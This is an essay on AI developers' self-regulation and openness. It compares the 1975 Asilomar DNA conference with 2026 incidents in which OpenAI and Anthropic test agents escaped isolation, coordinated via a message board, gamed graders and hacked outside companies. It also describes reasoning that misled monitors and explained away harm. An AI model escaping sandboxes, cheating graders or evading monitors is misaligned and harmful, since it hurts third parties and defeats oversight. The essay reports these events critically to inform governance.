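# Self-regulation and openness among AI developers, and the case for discussing costs and benefits in public

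## What developers are asked to do, and where the idea came from

AI developers are the companies and laboratories that train artificial intelligence models, and the researchers who work there. They know more about their systems than anyone else because they have the training records and test results, and they remember the failures that never reached customers. They also make their living from these systems, so they have a reason to play down the dangers they are best placed to notice. This conflict raises the question of what they should demand of themselves as the systems grow more capable.

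Several governments now have AI laws that cover part of what developers should do. But laws arrive late, and legislators depend on developers for much of what they know. So people inside and outside the industry have also asked developers to follow four norms: self-criticism, self-regulation, openness and public discussion. Norms are expectations that a community upholds mostly through reputation and conscience. A developer can often do well on one of the four and badly on the rest, which is easy to miss when they are lumped together as "being responsible".

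Self-criticism means that a developer looks for faults in its own systems and conduct and is ready to act on what it finds. If a company's testers discover that a new model gives usable advice on making a poison, and the company retrains the model before release, that is good self-criticism. But the company may still have no rule requiring it to test the next model, tell nobody what the testers found, and never ask anyone outside whether the model was worth building.

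Under self-regulation, developers write, monitor and enforce their own rules, alone or together. Under formal regulation, a public authority makes the rules and backs them with legal penalties. Co-regulation combines the two: industry writes or runs the rules, and a public authority approves, supervises or enforces them. AI companies mostly regulate themselves through safety frameworks and voluntary commitments. A safety framework is a published policy stating which safeguards a company will have in place when its models reach given levels of dangerous capability. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, often to a government, that no law requires. A company can follow its framework fully and still fail at self-criticism if the staff who run the required tests pick questions they expect the model to pass. It can also follow its framework while keeping the results to itself and ignoring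 what the public thinks of the capability thresholds.

Openness can be about capability or about risk. Openness about capability means publishing what lets others build or use a system, such as methods, code or model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are all anyone needs to run a copy). Openness about risk means publishing what lets others judge a system's dangers, such as test results, incidents and safety practices. A developer might post every alarming test result on the day of release and give full access to independent evaluators (outside organisations that test its models or examine its safety practices). That openness about risk is admirable, but there is little else to admire if the developer fixed none of the faults and has no rule that could have stopped the release.

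Public discussion means debating the technology's costs and benefits with people outside the field while decisions are still open. A chief executive could speak frankly to voters and parliaments about lost jobs and possible catastrophe while the company publishes no data that would let them check the warnings, makes no binding commitments, and understaffs its safety team.

Growing capability makes each of these failures worse. When a chatbot makes a mistake, a person usually has to act on it before it does any harm. A system that can run commands and log in to accounts can do the damage itself, as happened in 2026 when AI agents under test broke into the computers of outside organisations. Faults also become harder for outsiders to find. Anyone can tell that a spam filter is bad, but only a skilled and well-funded tester can tell whether a model is capable of attacking a power company's network.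 Most outsiders also get access to a model only after its release, and see little more than its answers.

As models become more capable, restraint becomes more necessary, but competition also makes it more tempting to abandon. A more capable model is worth more, so a two-month delay for repairs costs its developer more. This pressure is strongest for developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Some of them also expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Anyone who believes that a small lead will compound in this way has an extra reason to hurry.

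### The 1975 conference on recombinant DNA

The usual model for researchers who restrain themselves comes from early work on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg at first dismissed the worry, but he talked it over with colleagues and gave up the experiment a few months later.

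The matter became a general concern in the summer of 1973. At a conference in New Hampshire, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to any other DNA cut the same way. That afternoon, two younger participants asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, those who had not yet left voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and to publish the letter. The Academy asked Berg to take charge of the matter. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of these events. Donald Fredrickson, who wrote it, became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, in 1975.

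Berg gathered a handful of colleagues at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The eleven signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile science would have to wait. They asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signers included Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose own experiments had prompted the concern.

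Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, yet scientists everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, stopped experiments that were already under way. Biologists of the period did not always keep their promises, however. Fredrickson records that in 1972 the NIH began to share certain risky virus cultures only with researchers who signed an agreement on precautions, and that a number of the signers failed to follow it. One plausible reason for the difference is that a biologist who broke the moratorium would have had to publish the forbidden experiment to get any credit for it, whereas careless handling of a virus would not have shown up in a journal.

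The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers chose people who did such experiments or planned to, plus experts on the hazards, and Berg settled the final list. Journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the conference ended. A few lawyers came, but no other representatives of the public did. Science for the People, a group of critical scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate this work alone, but the conference never formally discussed it. Sydney Brenner, a Cambridge biologist on the organising committee, later said that most people read the letter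 and threw it away.

The agenda, like the guest list, was narrow. The printed programme, the National Academy of Sciences' *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), lists only technical sessions apart from one talk on public policy and one evening on law and ethics. The organisers asked speakers to play down the benefits of the research. David Baltimore, opening the meeting, excluded biological warfare from discussion, though he said recombinant DNA was possibly "the most potent technology for biological warfare". One of the conference's working groups wanted the final declaration to urge a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. Baltimore explained that the organisers dropped the passage because some participants saw the matter as a question of free inquiry. The conference did not seriously discuss the ethics of altering human beings either.

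Berg defended these omissions in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), arguing that gene therapy and engineered crops were still far off and that the three-day meeting had to focus on the hazard the scientists themselves had raised. That seems a fair reason for leaving out crops and therapy, but not weapons, since the Soviet Union, as Cobb notes, had started a secret programme to make biological weapons with recombinant DNA before the conference met. A vote at the conference would not have stopped that programme, though, as even the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet government had joined, did not stop it.

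By the third day the scientists were quarrelling over how to classify hazards. That evening, lawyers warned them about negligence suits and government inspectors, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over gene splicing. The warnings pushed the scientists towards agreement, and Fredrickson writes that they resolved to present a united front. Berg later conceded that participants had a stake in not leaving the rules to others. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants debated it clause by clause the next morning. Four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the moratorium letter the year before. Cohen protested that nobody could support a text without seeing its final wording.

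The guiding principle of the agreed text was that containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment, from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks and a shower on the way out. It deferred some experiments altogether, including the cloning of toxin genes and any culture of more than 10 litres that could make a harmful product. Berg and colleagues wanted strict standards at the start and expected them to change as knowledge grew.

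On 28 February, the day after the conference ended, the new NIH advisory committee held its first meeting and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Sixteen months later Fredrickson issued full guidelines, which took effect immediately for research by NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). The guidelines were never law, but an agency could enforce them on any researcher who took federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982), and the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. NIH (2002) reminded researchers that even a privately funded project has to comply if it takes place at an institution that receives any NIH support for recombinant DNA research.

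Asilomar led to something closer to co-regulation than to the self-regulation it is often praised for. Scientists wrote the rules, and a government funder made following them a condition of its grants. It is less clear whether companies outside the grant system had a choice. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, say that private firms complied voluntarily, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies compelled them. Only a small number of private laboratories used the technique then, so the answer made little practical difference.

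Congress considered twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979 and passed none. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff complained that an agency that paid for most of the research should not also regulate it. The scientists' goodwill did not remove this conflict of interest. The public got involved late and mostly without being invited, through city council hearings and a lawsuit. In 1978 the government put lay members on the NIH committee. Fredrickson had feared that they would not follow the science, but later thought they had calmed things down. Officials began loosening the rules in 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had done no harm.

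### The 2017 conference on AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, hosted more than 100 AI researchers, economists, lawyers, ethicists and philosophers at the same conference centre. The group produced 23 principles, which the institute published as the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). Five deal with research, thirteen with ethics and values, and five with longer-term issues.

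The fourth research principle, Research Culture, favours "a culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency" among researchers and developers. The fifth, Race Avoidance, reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Another principle requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed for recursive self-improvement. Public discussion gets the least support, since the principles recommend healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers but none calls for developers to discuss costs and benefits with everyone else.

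About 5,720 people have signed the Asilomar AI Principles, including 1,797 AI or robotics researchers. Among them are Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and two people who later led competing companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI. California's legislature voted unanimously to support the principles, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

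The signers agreed easily because the principles required so little of them. No signer had to stop anything, and "corner-cutting" has no measure as concrete as the litres and air locks that biologists argued over in 1975. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, the Harvard professor Joshua Greene points out that the principles are "not legally binding" and defends them as a way to build shared expectations before anyone has a strong incentive to break them. John Havens, who led an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, also liked the sentiment but wanted to know the next step.

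In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* quoted the principle that advanced AI needs planning and care to match its importance, said that such planning "is not happening", and described laboratories in an out-of-control race. It called on all of them to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Like Berg's request, this was a call for a moratorium, but it came from a non-profit instead of the people running the experiments. Berg thought that difference mattered a great deal, because he believed the public trusted the biologists for raising the alarm about their own work and making some sacrifice to do so.

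### Grants and markets

Academic biologists in 1975 also competed with one another. In 1971 Watson, then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told a junior NIH scientist the ways he could force the handover of some virus samples. But biologists wanted credit for discoveries, and to get it they had to publish their evidence and let others check it, so ambition pushed them towards openness. Companies compete for revenue, which often depends on keeping their methods secret.

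Biology itself later became more commercial. The South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that after the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let American universities own patents on federally funded inventions, venture capital poured in and researchers stopped talking freely for fear that a rival would get there first. The article questions whether anyone could repeat the meeting today. Berg had similar doubts in 2004 about stem cells and engineered crops. He expected such a conference to end in acrimony where economic self-interest and settled moral opposition are strong.

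Frontier AI developers also lack a funder like the NIH. Their money comes from investors and customers, who want the product, so no single funder is ready to make a conference statement a condition of funding the next day. When the AI principles were new, Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, suggested that skilled AI researchers could fill this gap because they are scarce enough to make demands of their employers, including demands about openness. Their leverage is weaker than the NIH's, since an employer can replace a researcher who resigns, while a university laboratory that lost its federal grants had few other sources of money.

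## Self-criticism inside a company

With no equivalent of the NIH to hold an AI company to its rules, the company's own staff are usually best placed to catch a dangerous fault in time. This helps only if someone searches for faults, the findings reach the people who make decisions, and those people change a decision because of them. The company also has to publish the error so that others can check the repair and look for the same fault in their own systems.

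These four steps are worth separating because their failures need different remedies. A company that never looked needs better tests, while one whose testers saw the problem in May but whose leaders learned of it in July needs a rule about who must tell whom. Publication is the most debatable step, since a company could make its models safer by finding and fixing faults in private. The case for publishing is that insiders often misdiagnose a problem at first, and one company's disclosure can prompt another to check its own records. Both happened in the summer of 2026.

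Self-criticism is easy to confuse with public worry about AI. A chief executive's warning of catastrophe may be sincere, but it applies to every developer's systems. Self-criticism is about a particular model or decision, and it usually has some downside for the speaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains both. The company published it after AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, escaped from one of its tests and attacked another company. In the post, OpenAI makes specific admissions about missed signals. It also calls the attack a "warning shot" both for OpenAI and "for the world". That is fair, since other developers' models did similar things that summer, but it makes one company's failure sound a bit like something outside anyone's control.

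Box-ticking compliance looks more like real self-criticism, because the company runs the required tests, but nobody tries hard to prove the reassuring conclusion wrong. Outsiders can sometimes tell. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote a risk report arguing that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed part of the report and wrote in the original version of its review that it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion may still have been right, but a company that reaches a reassuring answer by a weak argument has not criticised itself very hard. However, Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for the review, which a pure box-ticker would have little reason to do.

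### A company that never changes a release

Suppose a company runs every proposed test on every model, with competent staff and a generous budget, but in several years has never delayed or cancelled a release or changed a model because of a result. Is it self-critical?

Its managers could reply that the models were fine, which is quite believable over a few releases. Suppose that a company that acted on its tests would have to change one release in five. It would have about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of getting through ten releases without a change, and about a 1% chance of getting through twenty. The excuse therefore becomes less believable with every launch, but how quickly depends heavily on the one-in-five guess. If only one release in fifty had serious faults, a company would have a 67% chance of twenty clean releases in a row.

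Faults in the most capable models do not seem to be very rare. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said by late August 2026 that their models had hacked real systems during tests.

Another possibility is that the tests are too easy to pass. The company can check this by deliberately training a bad model and seeing whether its ordinary tests catch it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar experiment from that year. Researchers trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew models could cheat at. In simulated tests, this model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring, while none of the company's ordinary models misbehaved to the same degree. The researchers wanted to learn how cheating affects a model, but they also showed that these tests could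 distinguish a bad model from a better one.

In the worst case, the tests work but nobody acts on the results. One way to check is to ask managers which result would have stopped a release. If they can name one, and wrote it down before they saw the data, the company may be self-critical even if it has never stopped a release, because a careful developer can go years without getting such a result. If they can't name one, the tests are a formality and the company is not self-critical, however many it runs.

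The record also has to include repairs that customers never see. In February 2026 Anthropic threw away three days of training on a model called Claude Mythos Preview after its staff saw signs that the model was learning to fool its training process. That decision is a better example of self-criticism than delaying a launch by a week for show, but a count of delayed launches would miss it.

### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

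OpenAI tests how well its models can attack computer systems to decide which safeguards a public version should have. In July 2026 it was running such a test on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. To measure their full ability, it left off the safeguards used in customer versions and relied on isolation instead. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another.

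They got around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where, Axios reported, they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on the 19th, worked out the connection on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

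OpenAI's own account shows that there had been signs for weeks. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and an agent using a makeshift message board, which agents had set up to pass notes to one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and found them using the board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity knocked out a shared service. Engineers rebuilt it and closed the holes they had found, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the traffic between agents meant.

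The search for faults worked in these weeks, as people and software at OpenAI twice detected the right things before any outsider was harmed. But word did not get from the people who had seen the board to the leaders who could have drawn the conclusion. The decision on 27 June was a different failure, because the staff who made it knew about the board and let the test continue anyway. OpenAI's later reforms include clearer rules on who may stop a test, which suggests that this was unclear in June.

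On 29 September, The New York Times published a more damaging story by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman, which also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw messages from the exchange, but the claim that the company added no security measures afterwards comes from the workers, who spoke anonymously.

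Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company takes every security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting safety problems. Pusateri said that OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In DT Next's version of the story, Pusateri neither denied the e-mails nor explained the executives' answer.

The reporters describe executives who weighed the warning against the release date and chose the release date, which is not quite the same as ignoring it. This was a worse failure than the one in June, when an on-call team misjudged an alert, because this time the warning reached the executives and changed nothing. The e-mails do not contradict OpenAI's statement that its leaders were unaware of the message board, because the employees were complaining about weak monitoring in general.

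The employees were also right about the point that mattered. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on the tests that went wrong. After the attack, OpenAI concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, since the company had improved its methods with hindsight. But even a much later alert would have come well before 19 July.

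Outsiders who reported security flaws to OpenAI also had trouble. In July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote in a shared chat that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a security non-profit, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. His report languished until he contacted Stuckey and some friends at the company. They responded quickly, but warnings from people without such contacts will often get lost.

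OpenAI did let outsiders examine the attack itself. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board during the period they studied, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

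OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and they had quickly worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected an automatic grader to check how they had got those answers. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI's account put more weight on agents looking for solutions online. The difference is modest, but it affects the fix, since hiding the answers better would not have helped against agents that already had them.

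These findings support OpenAI's description of what the agents did, but they provide little evidence about how OpenAI behaved. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary for Redwood, listed what the agreement with OpenAI left out, including how well the safeguards worked and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. The events of May were also outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators wrote that they had pointed out every removal that mattered to their conclusions. Reporters made the e-mails public a month later. An embedded evaluator, with staff inside the company and access close to an employee's, would have been more likely to come across them.

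Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they wrote that this had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, though they stood by their substantive claims. It seems reasonable to trust their count of the agents and to read little into the friendly tone. The Decoder reported that METR had also proposed a more regular arrangement, in which companies would log all such incidents and investigate the root causes of the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work.

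OpenAI's changes address the steps that failed. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. Responders to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff now need a reason to continue a test, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop one. This is a large improvement, provided that nobody pressures them to find a reason to continue.

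An early trial of the new system gave mixed results. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got through the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review had found other cases nobody had noticed at the time. It paused training of its most advanced models. A few days later it said publicly that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, then its newest model, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The search had missed things again, but this time the researchers' concerns reached the people in charge.

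It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the company's conscience, because by then Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states had asked it to preserve documents. When the two employees wrote their e-mails, nobody outside the company was watching. A better test of OpenAI's self-criticism will be how it responds to a warning when it isn't under outside pressure.

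### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three break-ins. It published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

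An outside partner, the security firm Irregular, provided the tests. Each Claude model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's test environment was connected to the internet. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Another put malicious software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. A third broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

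The search was fast but started late. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first review had missed. The company had spent the spring tightening its security, but it admitted in its August post that this work had overlooked tests, especially those that outside partners ran. It had mostly reviewed only a sample of the records after the fact.

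In July, Anthropic gave a gentle diagnosis of the incidents, describing them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is the effort to make a model behave as its developers intend. It argued that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. It also pointed out that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas its own had used a connection that somebody had left open.

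Some observers thought Anthropic's disclosure was a boast. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased the company's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Such a disclosure does advertise how powerful a company's models are, and the comparison with OpenAI made this one look more like a boast. But what Anthropic published next is hard to explain as marketing.

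On 9 September Anthropic released a much longer assessment. The company had widened the search to about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found no further cases as serious as the four. It had also tested its July explanation. Researchers restarted the models from points partway through the incidents, changed the evidence and watched whether the models acted differently. When Claude Mythos 5, the model that had planted the malicious software, got stronger hints that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the same model that saw the evidence piece by piece, without the history, were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system.

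Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned. It identified two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would get in the way of its task, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish the task. It withdrew the earlier reading, which had relied on the models' own statements, and wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It found no sign that the models had worked together, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to conceal what they had done. However, it had studied the January incident less closely and had not yet assessed a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

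Anthropic's account in July made its models look impressive and blamed a bad setting. A company that only wanted publicity could have stopped there, but six weeks later Anthropic replaced that account with one that reflected worse on its product. This is the clearest self-criticism in either case, and it came from testing a convenient belief with an experiment that could have refuted it. Still, Anthropic was investigating itself, and its researchers admitted that they sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information. Those terms are much broader than the ones METR had at OpenAI.

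In the assessment, Anthropic also admits to a decision it made before releasing Mythos 5, when it had trained two versions of the model. The first was trained on early versions of tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for giving up when it meets a legitimate obstacle. The second was not trained on these tasks and was penalised for asking unnecessary questions. Anthropic chose the second version, which employees found much more usable. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within normal variation between runs.

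The company now calls the removal of those tasks a mistake that stemmed from "imperfect information", and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. That description seems fair, since the evidence that the tasks made a model lazy was weak and the drop in the scores was small. But the people who made the decision had seen the drop, and they put it down to noise because the version without the tasks was nicer to use. Unlike OpenAI's executives, they had no explicit warning, only the lower scores. It would have helped to decide beforehand how large a drop would rule out removing the tasks.

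Anthropic paused its higher-risk training for several weeks and halted cybersecurity tests until it had new controls. A live monitor now blocks attempts to break out of a test and alerts a person. Outside partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must check that the environment is sealed, confirm that the tasks can be solved and tell the model exactly what is off limits. Anthropic also added tests for the behaviour its earlier tests had missed, and it says it will no longer trade alignment for usability in this way as its models grow more powerful. At the end of August, some partners still had access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was still working out the rules for them.

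### Schedules, staff and spoiled tests

The OpenAI executives' answer shows the most obvious obstacle, the release date. Testing comes near the end of a model's development, when the company has already spent most of the money and scheduled the launch, so any fault that testers find is expensive.

The pressure also acts earlier and less visibly. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could vet them. Automated checks flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. In April the company froze all changes to these tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and let those back in only after repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. So a company can put fixing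 problems ahead of its schedule, at least for a month, though Anthropic conceded that some flawed tasks still got through afterwards.

Staff don't have to be greedy for this to happen. Many people at AI companies own shares that gain value from successful launches, which probably has some effect. But the reviewer who dismisses a flag and the on-call engineer who lets a test run have a more ordinary reason to let work continue. Their colleagues will soon know whose decision it was if they stop the work unnecessarily. If they wrongly let it continue, the harm comes later, often to strangers, and by then dozens of people have been involved. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good idea partly because it makes pausing the normal response, so nobody has to be brave to do it. Employees who liked the more usable version of Mythos 5 were innocent too. They were judging it as customers would, and customers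 don't usually see a model under the conditions in which it breaks into a company.

Training may also have made the safety tests unreliable, which is harder to fix. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the attempts that score well. If a task is broken and the only way to score is to cheat, the grader rewards cheating. OpenAI found that this had happened. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original obtained it, copied it and received a high reward. Such cheating became more common over training runs that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. A model trained this way may try to satisfy a safety test as it would any other grader.

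Developers try to guard against this by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This works only if the model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. If the grader also scores the reasoning, the model can learn to leave its cheating out of the reasoning while it continues to cheat. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this, but it discovered that it had accidentally scored the reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. Reasoning that looks honest can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model kept writing that the environment was a simulation, which misled the monitor. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

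Models' claims to be in a simulation also make test results hard to interpret. Many training tasks really are simulations, so models may lean towards that conclusion when in doubt. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the test that had gone wrong and ran its models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are both newer. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The 33% might therefore mean that Mythos 5.1 would attack real companies under pressure, or that it can recognise a simulation and sees no harm in causing damage inside one. Anthropic said that it could not tell how worrying the figure was.

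Test conditions also differ from the conditions of use. OpenAI found that its models became over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in this kind of test when it gave them the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. That is reassuring about customers' use, but the company's own researchers run models without that protection. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", and that the results companies publish before a release may not reflect how they actually use the model (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Anthropic's staff similarly say that building tests that predict how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. They expect it to get harder as models learn to recognise when they are being tested.

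## Rules a company sets for itself

People tend to argue about test results this unclear just before a launch, when those who want to go ahead have the most to lose. Companies write safety frameworks to settle part of the argument in advance. A framework starts with a threshold, a capability that would make a model dangerous enough to need extra protection. The company then decides how its staff will test for that capability, which safeguards it must have in place once a model has the capability, and who may accept the evidence and let work continue.

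Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted something similar, according to Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had hoped for this, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the idea a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes one way it works. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then almost always take more interest in the practice.

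### One threshold from start to finish

Anthropic has used its threshold for chemical and biological weapons more than any other. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic calls its ordinary safeguards AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) and the stricter ones required at this threshold ASL-3. It took the idea of numbered levels from the biosafety rules of American laboratories, which resemble the four levels of containment that the biologists agreed on at Asilomar.

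In February 2025 the threshold delayed a launch. Members of the safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nearly ready, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered thorough tests anyway. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. This account comes from Bloomberg, via Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which also reports that Amodei found the decision painful.

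About a year later, two employees warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, but the executives kept to their schedule. One plausible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's staff could point to a published rule that covered their exact concern. They were also asking for a week of tests, a much smaller request than a new monitoring system.

Later models were harder to judge. In a post explaining its latest overhaul of the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But a model can pass such tests and still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so the results don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long trial with real laboratory work to find out, but the evidence was still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared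 by the time the trial ended.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Software filters now check users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous content, though vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also tests the filters with its own attacks, pays people who find ways around them, and protects the model weights more closely than before.

Experts inside the company draft a risk assessment, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the work goes on. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models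 are already just as dangerous.

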